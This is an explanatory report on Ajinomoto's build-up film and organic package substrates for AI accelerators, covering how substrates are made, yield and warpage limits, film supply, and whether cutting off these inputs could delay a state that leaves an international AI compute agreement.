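# Build-up film and organic substrates as chokepoints in AI accelerator production

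## Package substrates and the question of a supply cut-off

A package substrate is a small multilayer circuit board that sits between a computer chip and the much larger board of the machine around it. Every leading AI accelerator, the kind of processor that trains and runs large AI models, sits on one. Accelerators and server processors use a type called flip-chip ball grid array (FC-BGA). Thin resin sheets called build-up film separate its layers of copper wiring. One Japanese company, Ajinomoto, supplies nearly all of this film under the brand name Ajinomoto Build-up Film (ABF). A few specialist firms, including Ibiden in Japan and Unimicron in Taiwan, use the film to make finished substrates.

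The narrow supply of film and substrates matters for international limits on AI. If governments agreed to cap the computing power available for AI, and one later left the agreement and began building beyond the cap, the others could refuse to sell it film or substrates. Whether that would slow it down depends on how much the state has stockpiled, what it can make itself, and which other inputs it is still waiting for.

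### From wafer to server

An accelerator starts as a circuit that a chip factory (a fab) prints many times on a silicon disc called a wafer. The fab or a contractor tests the copies and saws the wafer into separate dies. Blackwell, a recent generation of accelerators from the American designer Nvidia, uses two dies per package, each roughly 830 square millimetres, about the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Beside the dies are eight stacks of memory chips, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which other companies make in their own factories. Nvidia shipped an estimated 3.2 million Blackwell packages through the end of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of ABF substrates in data center silicon in 2026*.

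Dies and memory must exchange data at a rate that an ordinary substrate cannot carry. *FoldedHexaTorus* (2025), a paper on wiring between dies, attributes the limit on organic substrates to the large pitch, or spacing, of their solder bumps, and contrasts them with silicon interposers, which use much finer microbumps. An interposer is a thin, finely wired layer, usually of silicon, on which the packaging company first mounts the dies and memory side by side. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC sells this method as CoWoS, short for Chip on Wafer on Substrate, because chips go onto a wafer of interposers and the finished pieces of that wafer go onto substrates. Intel has a different method, EMIB, which *Chiplet-Gym* (2024) describes as placing small silicon bridges inside the organic substrate, with no separate interposer. Both methods need a substrate, but EMIB places greater demands on it.

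The packaging company then solders the assembly to the substrate, fits a lid or stiffener, and tests the finished package. Solder balls on the underside join the package to a circuit board, which goes into a server in a data-centre rack.

The substrate is therefore added late, after the most expensive parts have been joined. A company without substrates can still make dies and even mount them on interposers, but it cannot finish a working accelerator. The unfinished parts keep their value, and when substrates arrive again, the backlog can be finished as fast as the packaging lines allow, so a shortage may only delay output.

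### What the substrate is for

The contact pads on a die lie micrometres apart, while the traces on a server's circuit board lie hundreds of micrometres to millimetres apart, as Tom's Hardware explains, and no machine can solder one directly to the other. The substrate fans the fine connections out into coarse ones. A square centimetre holds 10,000 contacts spaced a tenth of a millimetre apart but only 100 spaced a millimetre apart, so a package is much larger than the silicon on it and its wiring needs many layers. Some contacts carry signals that must stay separate all the way down, but many others carry power or ground, which the substrate can merge into broad sheets of copper.

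Power delivery is itself demanding because a processor that draws 1,000 watts at 0.8 volts takes 1,250 amperes. At that current, every 10 micro-ohms of resistance along the path turns about 16 watts into heat. *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that package resistance has fallen slowly compared with the growth in losses. Adding copper layers reduces the losses, but each needs another layer of film.

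The substrate also holds the package flat. Its core is a stiff sheet of resin reinforced with woven glass, and the manufacturer builds up wiring layers on both faces. Silicon, copper and resin expand by different amounts in the heat of soldering, so a weak or uneven substrate bends and pulls its solder joints apart.

### The withdrawal scenario

The agreement considered here limits AI compute and verifies chip production. Inspectors count new accelerators as they leave the factory and track them to declared data centres. One state withdraws when it already has accelerator wafers or will soon receive them from its fabs. The other parties refuse to supply it with build-up film, finished substrates or both, and want to know how many months this will delay its new compute.

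To make accelerators, the state would need not only wafers but also high-bandwidth memory, which only three companies make in quantity, and a packaging plant that can do CoWoS-type assembly. If it sends its dies abroad for packaging, foreign governments can stop the packaging company from serving it, and the supply of substrates hardly matters. Restricting film and substrates could make a difference only if the state has dies, memory and packaging lines within its reach, from its own plants or from stock, but still buys its film or boards from countries inside the agreement.

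Refusing to supply parts also does not affect the accelerators that such a state already runs. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) discuss this problem in terms of breakout time, which they define as the time between a group's first attempt to create a superintelligence and its success. They concede that breakout could be quick for a country that keeps its chips. They estimate that if the world dismantled its existing chips and the supply chain behind them, a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure.

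### What the published proposals provide

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligent AI. Their paper includes a full draft treaty. A party may withdraw from the treaty on 12 months' notice. During that year it must either transfer its large chip clusters and assets such as advanced chip-making equipment to approved holders outside its territory or make them permanently inoperable. After withdrawing, it remains subject to what the draft calls protective actions, which can go as far as cyber operations, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware, with force as a last resort.

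The draft also sets a presumption of denial for transfers of AI chips and chip-making equipment to states outside the agreement. Sales of equipment between parties need the consent of an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, which weighs the risk that the buyer will withdraw from the agreement. The council may also cap yearly production of AI chips so that no party builds up the capacity for a "rapid breakout".

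A state that honoured the withdrawal clause would have no chip-making equipment left, so it would have no use for build-up film. Cutting off the supply would matter if the state kept its factories in violation of the clause. Scher and colleagues take that possibility seriously, noting that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and that sanctions failed to stop its nuclear programme.

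The draft by Scher and colleagues defines chip-making equipment as equipment to fabricate, test, assemble or package AI chips. Build-up film is a material and a finished substrate is a component, so on a plain reading the presumption of denial covers neither. The draft does put "key inputs to chip production" under monitoring and leaves the details to an annex, where negotiators could list film and substrates. But monitoring alone would not block sales, so unless supplier governments acted as soon as they received notice, a departing state might spend the 12 months stockpiling both.

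Lennart Finke of ETH Zürich recommends a much shorter notice period of four months in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). The recommendation is based on a scenario in which a state outside the agreement has acquired enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and is starting to build the data centre, and the parties need time to stay ahead. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and the fastest one planned at gigawatt scale will take twelve. Finke assumes that the parties cannot reliably prevent or predict the growth of compute elsewhere. An effective supply refusal would weaken that assumption.

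Other papers discuss denial but not withdrawal. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that signatories use export controls to keep high-end hardware from states that stay out. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating AI chips like enriched uranium and also controlling "the components used to manufacture them", a phrase broad enough to include substrates. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares the nuclear and AI chip supply chains. Each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one. The paper also raises the main objection to denial, which is that it gives the excluded state a reason to build its own supply chain.

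*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Six include tracking of chip production. Only two include export controls on chip-making equipment, and those two also include production caps. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that, in the worst case, the parties could halt production of new chips because so few plants and suppliers exist. They point to TSMC's advanced logic chips and CoWoS packaging, the three makers of high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. Scher and colleagues name nearly the same steps. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, lists fabs, memory and lithography. None of these lists includes package substrates or build-up film.

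The proposals also do not estimate the delay that losing any one input would cause. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the key bottlenecks in the chip supply chain and the breakout time for secret chip production as open research questions.

Economic modelling gives some idea of how long a delay would have to be to matter. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), by the Texas A&M economist Li Gan, models a pause between a leading and a following country in which one side may secretly resume development. In its worked example, the follower would need 12 months to catch the halted leader at the start of the pause but only 5.74 months two years later, because installed compute doubles every six months. Cooperation can no longer be sustained once the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months. On this scale, an extra three months would matter a good deal. Gan describes the numbers as illustrative,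 and they concern a secret advance on compute that the follower already has. The same mechanism still applies here, because slower growth of compute leaves the other side more time to respond.

### Refusing film and refusing substrates

Cutting off film hurts a state that has substrate factories. Once their stock of film runs out, the factories must stop or switch to another material, if they can qualify one. The cut-off achieves little if the state can still import finished boards, so the parties imposing it would have to withhold those as well. If foreign companies own the factories, the state could seize the buildings and machines, but it would still need film to make substrates.

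A withdrawing state without substrate factories buys no film, so an embargo on film would not affect it directly. An embargo on finished substrates would affect its packaging lines as soon as its stock ran out. This embargo would take more diplomacy because several countries have substrate makers, and one willing seller with enough capacity could undo it, whereas film comes almost entirely from one company under one government. That government could help enforce the substrate embargo by allowing film sales only to factories that promise not to supply the withdrawing state.

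Stockpiled film also has more uses than stockpiled substrates. A factory can use a roll of film in any substrate it knows how to make, but a finished substrate fits only one package design because its pads have to match the chip above and the circuit board below. A stockpile of substrates therefore loses its value when the state moves to a new accelerator.

### The critical path

Project planners call the chain of steps that finishes last the critical path, because it alone sets the completion date. Take a state that needs two things for a new AI cluster. The first line uses Finke's figure for a planned gigawatt site, and the durations in the second are invented:

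- Data centre with power and cooling: 12 months.
- Accelerators: 6 months for substrates, 2 for packaging and testing, 2 for servers and installation, 10 months in all.

The cluster starts running in month 12, and the accelerators have two months of slack. If a cut-off delays the substrates by one month, the cluster is still finished on time. If it delays them by six, the accelerators are ready in month 16 and the cluster is four months late. In general, the cluster's delay is the substrate delay minus the slack, or zero if the slack is larger. If the state could build its data centre in four months, as the fastest builder so far has, the accelerators would already be the last item to finish, and a six-month substrate delay would delay the cluster by six months.

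The rule applies to memory too. Suppose the same state cannot obtain high-bandwidth memory until month 15. Packaging, testing and installation take another four months, so its cluster starts running in month 19 whether its substrates take 6 months or 12. When components are sourced in parallel, only the longest delay affects the completion date, but delays within one supply line add up, because late film delays substrates and late substrates delay packaging.

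Accelerators for a buildout arrive in batches, and a state can start using the first thousands while it waits for the rest. A state that had stockpiled enough substrates for the first batch would start on time and fall behind later, so the size of the stockpile matters as much as the length of the interruption.

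## How a build-up substrate is made

A substrate factory works on large rectangular panels and cuts them into single boards near the end. A common panel measures about 510 by 515 mm, enough for 25 boards of 90 mm per side. The factory builds up the wiring on the core in alternating layers of film and copper. Most of the dimensions are in micrometres (µm), or thousandths of a millimetre, and a human hair is roughly 70 µm thick.

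### The core

The glass-reinforced core starts with copper on both faces. *Package Substrate Solutions* (2024), a data sheet from the Japanese maker Kyocera, gives a typical core thickness of 400 to 1,600 µm. The manufacturer drills holes through the core, plates their walls with copper to carry current between the faces, and fills the remaining space with resin. It then etches a fairly coarse wiring pattern into the copper on each face.

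These plated through-holes are the only electrical path between the upper and lower halves of the finished board, so a crack in the plating can ruin the board. The plugs also have to be level with the surface, because film laid over a dent sinks into it and the layers above dip too.

Kyocera also sells cores 150 to 250 µm thick with laser-drilled holes filled with solid copper. The shorter, thicker connections carry power with less loss, but a thin core bends more easily. Samsung Electro-Mechanics' *Package Substrate*, a product page, lists mass production of boards with up to 20 layers on cores of 800 and 1,200 µm, 12 layers on a 400 µm core, and 10 on a 250 µm core.

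### Laying the film

Once the core is finished, the factory adds layers of build-up film, which contains no woven glass, to both sides. Lasers can drill this film, according to the Polymer Innovation Blog. A vacuum laminator uses heat and pressure to bond a sheet of it to each face of the panel. A hot metal press then flattens the surface while a sheet of polyester (PET) protects the film.

The film has to soften enough to flow into the gaps between copper traces 12 to 15 µm high, and still end up flat and equally thick. KLA, an American maker of inspection equipment, lists uneven thickness as one of the main problems at this step because it changes the electrical behaviour of the wiring and the depth of the holes the laser must drill. KLA expects film thickness to fall to about 10 µm as wiring becomes finer.

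Air can also stay trapped between the film and the copper. The vacuum removes most of it, but any bubble that remains is a void. Copper can enter the void during plating and short-circuit two layers. Voids are hard to find because silica particles in the film and ordinary surface roughness can look like bubbles on camera.

The factory then pre-cures the panel, heating it to harden the resin partway. The resin must be firm enough to hold its shape during drilling. If it is too soft, the cleaning bath that follows removes too much of it, and if it is too hard, the bath cannot roughen its surface properly. Inspectors usually look for voids after pre-curing.

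### Drilling and cleaning the holes

A laser now drills microvias, small holes through the film that end on the copper pads of the layer below. Most factories use carbon-dioxide lasers. KLA explains that copper does not absorb their light, so drilling stops at the pad without damaging it. Carbon-dioxide lasers are also cheaper and faster than ultraviolet lasers, and more powerful, with an output of 80 watts or more against 20 to 30 watts. However, their wide beam makes it difficult to drill holes under about 40 µm. For holes between 40 and 60 µm, operators drill through the PET sheet instead of removing it first, because the hole narrows on its way down.

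Ultraviolet lasers drill smaller holes than carbon-dioxide lasers but can burn through the copper pad. *半導体の高機能化を支えるパッケージング技術の動向と課題* (片桐, 2026), a presentation from the Japanese substrate maker Shinko, gives via diameters of 40 to 50 µm for carbon-dioxide lasers and 7 to 10 µm for ultraviolet ones. Mitsubishi Electric's *DUV レーザーで半導体基板に世界最小の穴あけ加工を実現* (2024) reports 3 µm holes drilled in Ajinomoto's film in the laboratory, in work with partners including the University of Tokyo and Ajinomoto's film subsidiary. The film was only 3 µm thick and lay on glass, so the result is weak evidence of what is possible on today's accelerator boards, where 40 µm is still normal.

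The film has to vaporise cleanly and leave a round hole, but a misplaced hole is the larger risk. A via that misses its pad leaves an open connection or touches the wiring next to it, and finer boards have smaller pads. The laser therefore has to locate alignment marks on each panel, and reading more marks improves accuracy but slows the machine.

Drilling leaves a thin smear of resin on the copper at the bottom of each hole. A process called desmear removes it. The panel passes through a bath that swells the resin, a permanganate bath that dissolves some of it, and a third bath that neutralises the permanganate. This treatment also roughens the surface of the film with tiny pits, which help the copper deposited later stick to it.

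Engineers at the chemicals company Dow tested the process on an Ajinomoto film (*Metallization for Semi-Additive Processing of Build-Up Dielectric Materials, Part I*, I-Connect007, 2010). With standard chemicals, the force needed to peel the copper off fell from 0.63 to 0.49 kilograms-force per centimetre after 100 hours at 130°C and 85% humidity. With chemicals adjusted for the film, it started at 0.71 and stayed at 0.60 or more, which they considered sufficient. The figures are old and come from a company that sold the chemicals, but they show how much the copper's adhesion depends on matching the baths to the film. A factory that changes its film has to adjust these steps again.

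High-speed signals lose more energy along a rough copper surface. According to PCB007 Magazine (2020), the process requires strong adhesion without much roughening, which is difficult because films contain different resins and fillers.

### Making the copper wiring

The factory next covers the film with a seed layer of copper about 1 µm thick, which conducts current for later plating. A chemical bath deposits this layer without electricity, starting from particles of palladium and tin that stick to the film. The copper has to reach the bottom of every via. In the Dow tests, a conventional bath left almost none at the bottom of vias 50 µm wide, and the engineers had to change the copper concentration and the surfactant to correct this.

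Workers then laminate a light-sensitive layer called resist over the seed copper. An imaging machine exposes the wiring pattern, and a developer washes away the resist where copper should grow. According to KLA, most factories draw the pattern directly with lasers or ultraviolet lamps, while the more advanced ones project it through a mask. Fine lines leave little room for focus error, and the panel is never perfectly flat. Heat and chemicals also make the panel stretch and shrink, so the machine has to adjust the pattern to match the distorted layers below.

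In an electroplating bath, copper grows in the channels and fills the vias. The factory then strips the resist and briefly etches the whole panel to remove the thin seed copper between the traces. This method, called the semi-additive process, requires etching away much less copper than cutting traces out of a thick copper sheet. Removing a 1 µm seed also takes roughly 1 µm off each side of a trace, so a trace plated 11 µm wide ends up about 9 µm wide. Removing a 4 µm seed would shrink the same trace to about 3 µm. If the etch is too short, leftover copper short-circuits the traces. If it is too long, it thins the traces or undercuts them until they lift.

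Makers describe the result by line and space, the width of a trace and of the gap beside it. Samsung Electro-Mechanics mass-produces boards at 9/12 µm. Shinko's presentation shows 10/12 µm lines in 15 µm thick copper and 8/8 µm lines in 12 µm thick copper. A speaker in a talk reported by I-Connect007 said that the ordinary semi-additive process can make lines of 10 to 20 µm, and that finer lines need a seed layer of 50 to 500 nanometres deposited from vapour. Judging by the production figures, makers already seem to use a chemically deposited seed for lines slightly below 10 µm.

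### Repeating the pass and finishing the board

The factory then laminates new film over the wiring and repeats the sequence. Each pass adds a layer to both faces, so a 10-X-10 board, with ten layers on each side of the core, needs ten passes for its 20 layers. A board with wiring on only one face would curl as the resin hardened and cooled, and matching layers on the other face balance most of that pull. Lamination, curing and plating treat both faces together, but many drilling and exposure machines work on one face at a time, so building both faces in each pass saves less time in those steps.

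The first layer of film in a 10-X-10 board must withstand nine more rounds of lamination, heating and wet chemistry without cracking or separating from its copper. Each round also builds on the surface the previous one left, so an uneven layer makes the next one harder to expose accurately.

After the last pass, the factory coats both faces with solder mask, a protective resin with openings over the contact pads. It adds a thin metal finish to the pads and places solder bumps on the side that will meet the chip. On Kyocera's roadmap, the bump spacing in volume production shrinks from 130 to 110 µm, so the openings shrink as well, and a misaligned one can leave a bump resting on resin instead of metal. Machines cut the panel into boards, and the factory tests each board for broken and short-circuited connections and checks its flatness. It then packs the good boards for the packaging company.

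Assembly later heats the package to around 250°C, according to Tom's Hardware, and moisture left in the film can turn to steam and split the layers apart.

### Larger boards with more layers

Accelerators are combining more dies and memory stacks, so their substrates are getting larger. The Taiwanese brokerage KGI lists the dimensions of Nvidia's substrates in *ABF 載板 2027-28 供不應求缺口擴大* (2026). The substrate for Hopper, the 2022 generation, measured 54.7 by 55.8 mm. Blackwell's measures 81.5 by 74.8 mm, and that of its successor, Rubin, measures 100 by 91 mm and has 18 to 20 layers. Rubin Ultra, a larger version, needs a substrate of 153 by 77.5 mm, almost four times the area of Hopper's.

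According to Tom's Hardware, Ibiden, one of the largest substrate makers, plans to move its most advanced boards from 10-X-10 at 90 mm per side in 2026 to 12-X-12 at 110 mm in 2028 and 14-X-14 at 130 mm or more from 2030.

Kyocera's 2024 plan, which runs to 2027, is similar but lists volume production and samples separately. Volume production stays at ten layers per side while the largest board grows to 120 mm. Samples go up to 14 layers per side and 130 mm, with lines as fine as 5/5 µm. It would not be unusual for volume production to start several years after the first sample, so the meaning of a date on such a roadmap depends on which of the two it refers to.

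Nan Ya PCB, a Taiwanese maker, currently uses an 11+N+11 structure, with 11 build-up layers on each side of a core that has N layers. Tom's Hardware gives Nan Ya's targets as 24 layers in 2026 and more than 24 in the first half of 2027, with line/space shrinking from 9/12 to 8/8 and then to 6/7 µm. The 2026 target means 12 build-up layers per side if the company doesn't count the core, or the current structure with a two-layer core if it does.

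Tom's Hardware also reports that Ajinomoto expects a representative AI package to grow from "100 mm²" in 2026 to "120 mm²" from 2031. These figures must mean 100 and 120 mm per side, because even one accelerator die of 830 mm² would not fit on a 100 mm² package.

### Yield and factory time

A board works only if all its layers work. If each layer is good with probability y, and defects in different layers are independent, a board with n build-up layers has a yield of yⁿ. At 99% per layer, 20 layers yield 82% and 28 layers yield 75%. At 98%, the figures are 67% and 57%. A 90% yield from 28 layers requires a 99.6% yield on each layer. Losses in the core, the solder mask and the bumps lower the board's yield further.

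The formula is only a rough guide, because real defects cluster. A bad plating bath can ruin a whole panel at once, and a panel that has shrunk unevenly tends to cause problems in every later layer. Makers don't disclose their actual yields.

Larger boards also have a lower yield per layer, because they have more area on which a dust particle can land. Suppose a factory achieves a 99% yield per layer at 90 mm and the number of defects per square centimetre stays the same. A 130 mm board has 2.1 times the area, so its yield per layer falls to about 98%. The table applies this assumption to Ibiden's plan, with square boards cut from a 510 by 515 mm panel.

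| | 2026 | 2028 | From 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 10-X-10 | 12-X-12 | 14-X-14 |
| Board size | 90 mm | 110 mm | 130 mm |
| Boards per panel | 25 | 16 | 9 |
| Passes per panel | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| Yield at 99% per layer | 82% | 79% | 75% |
| Yield at constant defect density | 82% | 70% | 56% |
| Good boards per 100 panel passes, at constant defect density | 204 | 93 | 36 |

With the same machines and the same defect density, the factory would ship fewer than a fifth as many boards. Most of the loss comes from the panel holding 9 boards instead of 25. Larger packages carry more silicon, so computing power per pass falls by less than the number of boards does. Makers will presumably also reduce their defect density by 2030. Even so, a capacity figure in boards per month is of little use without the size and layer count of the boards.

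A defective board also wastes capacity after the defect appears, because it stays in its panel until the end and the factory keeps adding film and copper to it. The final test normally catches the defect before the packaging company mounts expensive dies on the board.

### Warpage

As a package cools from soldering at 250°C to room temperature, a 50 mm length of silicon shrinks by about 0.03 mm and the same length of copper by about 0.2 mm. Solder and glue hold the materials together, so the difference bends the package, an effect called warpage. If the underside is not flat enough, some solder balls don't touch the circuit board and others press into adjacent ones. Even joints that form properly remain under stress and may crack after repeated heating and cooling.

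If a board bends with a constant curvature, the height of its bow grows with the square of its length. A bow of 0.10 mm across 90 mm becomes 0.18 mm across 120 mm and 0.21 mm across 130 mm, but the gap that the solder balls can bridge does not grow.

Organic substrates become gradually harder to keep flat as they get larger. Tom's Hardware reports that they lose usable flatness above roughly 120 mm per side, but makers do not treat that as a fixed limit. Kyocera plans samples at 130 mm, Ibiden has the same size on its roadmap, and the long side of Rubin Ultra's board is 153 mm. The achievable size depends on the rest of the package. A metal stiffener around the edge helps, as does a core that expands less when heated. A thicker core helps a great deal because the stiffness of a flat sheet rises with the cube of its thickness. A 1,200 µm core is more than three times as stiff as an 800 µm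 core of the same material, but it also lengthens the through-holes that deliver power. Shinko lists glass cores as one way to keep large boards stiff, and names falling yield from extra layers as a separate problem to solve.

### From start to shipment

Each layer is built on the finished layer below it, so the passes for one panel must run one after another. More machines let a factory process more panels at once but do not make a single panel finish much sooner.

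Makers seldom publish cycle times, the time from starting a panel to shipping its boards. SEMI, the chip equipment industry's trade association, reported lead times of 14 weeks or more for FC-BGA substrates during an earlier shortage. A lead time runs from order to delivery and includes the wait for a free place on the line, so it overstates factory time when lines are full. If, for illustration, each pass took three days and the core and finishing steps together took three weeks, a 10-X-10 board would take 51 days and a 14-X-14 board 63.

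Because the build-up sequence is long, a factory that runs out of film will have many unfinished panels, and it can ship only the boards that have already received their last sheets of film. If it sees the shortage coming, it can stop starting new panels and save its remaining film for those closest to completion. With the times assumed here, it would have 30 days' worth of panels in the build-up stage, on average half built, and finishing them all would take as much film as it normally uses in about 15 days. If the factory kept starting new panels until the film ran out, most of the panels in build-up would sit unfinished until deliveries resumed.

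## Ajinomoto's film and how much of it an accelerator uses

How long a substrate factory's stock of film would last after a cut-off depends on how much film each board uses and how long a roll stays usable. Ajinomoto Fine-Techno, a subsidiary of the food company Ajinomoto, makes the film. Each roll has a layer of resin 10 to 100 µm thick between a PET carrier sheet and a thin polypropylene cover. The resin is solid but only partly hardened, so it can flow during lamination.

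### What the film contains

The film's main ingredients are epoxy resin, a hardener that links the epoxy molecules into a rigid network, and fine particles of silica, the main component of glass. Some grades also contain cyanate ester, a resin that absorbs less of a signal's energy. Ajinomoto does not publish the recipe. Polymer consultant Jeffrey Gotro describes the main production steps from the company's conference slides (Gotro (2018), *Polymers in Electronic Packaging*). The company mixes the ingredients into a liquid varnish and spreads it on the carrier sheet. It then dries the coating into a film, adds the cover sheet and winds the film onto a roll.

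The film already contains its hardener, so the substrate factory only has to heat it, typically for 90 minutes at 180 to 190°C. This final cure has to be hotter than the resin's glass transition temperature, the temperature at which the hardened resin softens. Otherwise the resin turns glassy and the reaction stalls before it finishes.

Silica hardly expands with heat, whereas plain epoxy expands several times as much as copper, so a film with more silica expands more like the copper around it. The filler also raises the film's dielectric constant, which slows signals and increases the capacitance between neighbouring traces. Gotro's Polymer Innovation Blog describes an Ajinomoto film with a dielectric constant below 3.0. It expands more than the company's standard grades, probably because it contains less filler. Silica also makes the film harder to drill with a laser.

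### Differences between grades

Ajinomoto Fine-Techno USA's one-page brochure *Ajinomoto Build-up Film (ABF)* (2021) lists four grades. GX92 is an epoxy film, and GZ41 is a blend of epoxy and cyanate ester. GL was the newest of the four, and Ajinomoto has not disclosed its chemistry.

| | GX92 | GXT31 | GZ41 | GL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal expansion, 30–150°C (ppm/K) | 39 | 23 | 20 | 20 |
| Glass transition temperature (°C) | 168 | 172 | 198 | 171 |
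| Dielectric constant at 5.8 GHz | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Loss factor at 5.8 GHz | 0.018 | 0.014 | 0.0074 | 0.0044 |

The first row gives expansion in millionths of the length per degree. Copper expands by about 17. If free to expand, an 80 mm strip of GX92 heated by 120 degrees would grow by 0.37 mm, a strip of GL by 0.19 mm and a strip of copper by 0.16 mm. In a substrate, the difference between the film and the copper adds to warpage.

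The loss factor measures how much of a signal's energy the insulator turns into heat. For a trace surrounded by film, the loss in decibels per metre is about 91 × f × √Dk × Df, where f is the frequency in gigahertz, Dk the dielectric constant and Df the loss factor. Over 50 mm at 5.8 GHz, a signal loses 0.85 decibels in GX92, or 18% of its power, and 0.21 decibels in GL, or 5%. Decibel losses rise in proportion to frequency, so at four times the frequency the same trace would lose 54% of the power in GX92 and 18% in GL if the loss factors stayed the same. Resistance in the copper adds further loss, which GL reduces because it has the smoothest surface of the four.

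Palliser Capital (2026), in *味の素の価値の最大化*, calls GL-type film the de facto standard for the boards under AI processors. Palliser is a British investment fund that holds Ajinomoto shares and has campaigned for higher film prices, so it benefits if the film looks indispensable. The values in the brochure still support the preference for GL, because accelerators send data through their substrates at high speed.

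A withdrawing state therefore could not count every roll in its factories as accelerator film. If it were in a hurry, it might still use an older grade and accept a worse product, with slower links or shorter traces.

### Storage and shelf life

The brochure gives no storage temperature or shelf life, and neither does Gotro. He reasons that the curing reaction must need a high temperature to start, because the film has to survive storage and handling at room temperature.

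The shelf life of prepreg, a glass cloth soaked in partly cured resin, gives a rough idea of how long build-up film keeps. According to the *S1000-2M* data sheet from Shengyi Technology, a Chinese laminate maker, the company's prepreg for ordinary circuit boards keeps for three months below 23°C and 50% humidity, and for six months at 5°C. Refrigerated sheets need at least four hours at room temperature before use, and sheets that absorb moisture bond less well. Build-up film has no glass and a different resin, so it could keep for a shorter or longer time.

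If the film also lasted only about six months in cold storage, a state could not build up a stockpile over several years. It could buy a large amount shortly before withdrawing, but it would have to laminate all of it within six months or accept a rising share of defects. The shelf life is the period the supplier guarantees, though, and film can remain usable after it expires. A factory with no other supply could test old rolls and use those that still flowed properly.

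This shelf-life limit no longer applies once a factory has cured the film into a finished board. A state worried about expiry could make its film into boards early, but this would commit it to one package design.

### Origin and market share

Ajinomoto began in 1909 as a maker of the seasoning monosodium glutamate. It developed the film from its amino-acid chemistry in the 1990s. Shigeo Nakamura, who became the company's president in February 2025, helped develop it. A major chipmaker first used the film to package its chips in 1999, according to Cadence's *Why Ajinomoto Build-Up Film (ABF) is Used in IC Packaging*. Its use then spread to processors for PCs and game consoles, long before AI accelerators became an important market.

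The company now claims more than 95% of the market, according to Quartr's *Ajinomoto (2802) Investor update summary* (2026), which covers a September company briefing. Palliser puts the share at about 95% overall and about 100% for high-end AI data centres. An abstract from the market research seller MarketPublishers, *Global ABF (Ajinomoto Build-up Film) Supply, Demand and Key Producers, 2023-2029* (2023), gives 98% and names Sekisui Chemical, WaferChem and Taiyo Ink among the other producers. Ajinomoto's dominance is not in dispute, but its exact share is uncertain. These figures may all come from the company itself, and none is identified as a share of area or of money.

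Ajinomoto keeps this position partly by developing film for each customer and working with chip designers and substrate makers early in product development. Customers approve a film for a particular process, and switching to another film can lower yield or force a redesign. The film is also cheap compared with the finished accelerator, so a customer saves little by switching.

If Ajinomoto's output of roughly 2 million m² a month is 95% of the world's, other companies make about 105,000 m² a month. By the area calculation below, that would cover about 800,000 Blackwell-sized accelerator packages a month. A state that has lost access to Ajinomoto's film would have more trouble finding a rival film that its factories can use at a good yield than finding enough film.

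### How Ajinomoto makes the film

Ajinomoto makes the varnish itself and outsources the other steps, according to Quartr's summary. This keeps the secret part of the process in-house and leaves the more ordinary work to contractors. A government could therefore stop the supply at the varnish stage, although contractors might hold some finished film. The summary also mentions sites in China, Taiwan and the United States but does not specify which produce anything and which only support customers.

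The film subsidiary has two production bases, its headquarters in Kawasaki and a plant in Gunma Prefecture, where an automated factory began operating in 2025. A third will follow at Kani in Gifu Prefecture. TrendForce's *Ajinomoto Boosts Chip Materials Business With ¥1.2B Land Buy for 2032 Plant* (2026) reports construction will start in 2028 and production in 2032. Nakamura has said the company could bring these dates forward if customers need it. The parent company plans to absorb the subsidiary on 1 April 2027, according to *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

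Reports differ on how much the company is investing. Quartr's summary gives ¥25 billion (about $156 million) for 2023 to 2030, and Palliser expects a similar sum to increase capacity by about 50% by 2030. An earlier report, TrendForce's *Japanese Firm Ajinomoto to Invest JPY 25 Billion by 2030* (2025), described at least ¥25 billion of new spending on top of ¥25 billion already spent. Nakamura similarly promised to invest "the same amount or more by 2030" in TechRadar's *Japanese firm behind ubiquitous MSG is ramping up production of key material*. The total is therefore either ¥25 billion or at least ¥50 billion. Both are small for a business that earned ¥54.6 billion in operating profit in the year to March 2026, so money is unlikely to limit the expansion.

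Ajinomoto could also raise output without new plants. It told investors that it could move from one shift to several, but did not say how much output would increase. That would depend on whether the contractors and raw-material suppliers could keep up. It is unclear from the summary which steps run on a single shift, but a second shift at the slowest step could nearly double output.

Ajinomoto depends on suppliers too. Digital Today, a Korean news site, reported in June 2026 that prices of some organic solvents Ajinomoto buys were rising and that tension in the Middle East could cause shortages of resin feedstocks and fillers. Nakamura said the company had seen no direct effect and that buying from several sources helped.

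### Whether film is short

Nakamura also said in June that Ajinomoto could meet demand until 2030 on its current outlook, with more uncertainty after that. He suggested that the bottleneck might be substrate production capacity. Several reports from the same year describe a shortage, but most concern substrates.

Nvidia, AMD and the largest cloud companies are reserving capacity through 2028 and asking suppliers to plan further expansion for 2029 and 2030, according to Wang (2026), in *AI chip demand revives co-investment deals as ABF substrate capacity fills*. Goldman Sachs expects demand for ABF substrates to exceed supply by about 10% in the second half of 2026, 21% in 2027 and 42% in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ajinomoto reportedly cuts critical chip packaging film supply to China by 30%*, an August article whose headline claim rests on unnamed sources. A lack of substrate factories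 could cause this entire gap even if film were plentiful.

The evidence of a film shortage is weaker. Palliser wrote in March that lead times had doubled, citing its supply-chain checks. Tom's Hardware reports that Ajinomoto ran at full utilisation in the second quarter of 2026, producing roughly 2 million m² a month. That is compatible with Nakamura's claim if "full" refers to the current shift pattern.

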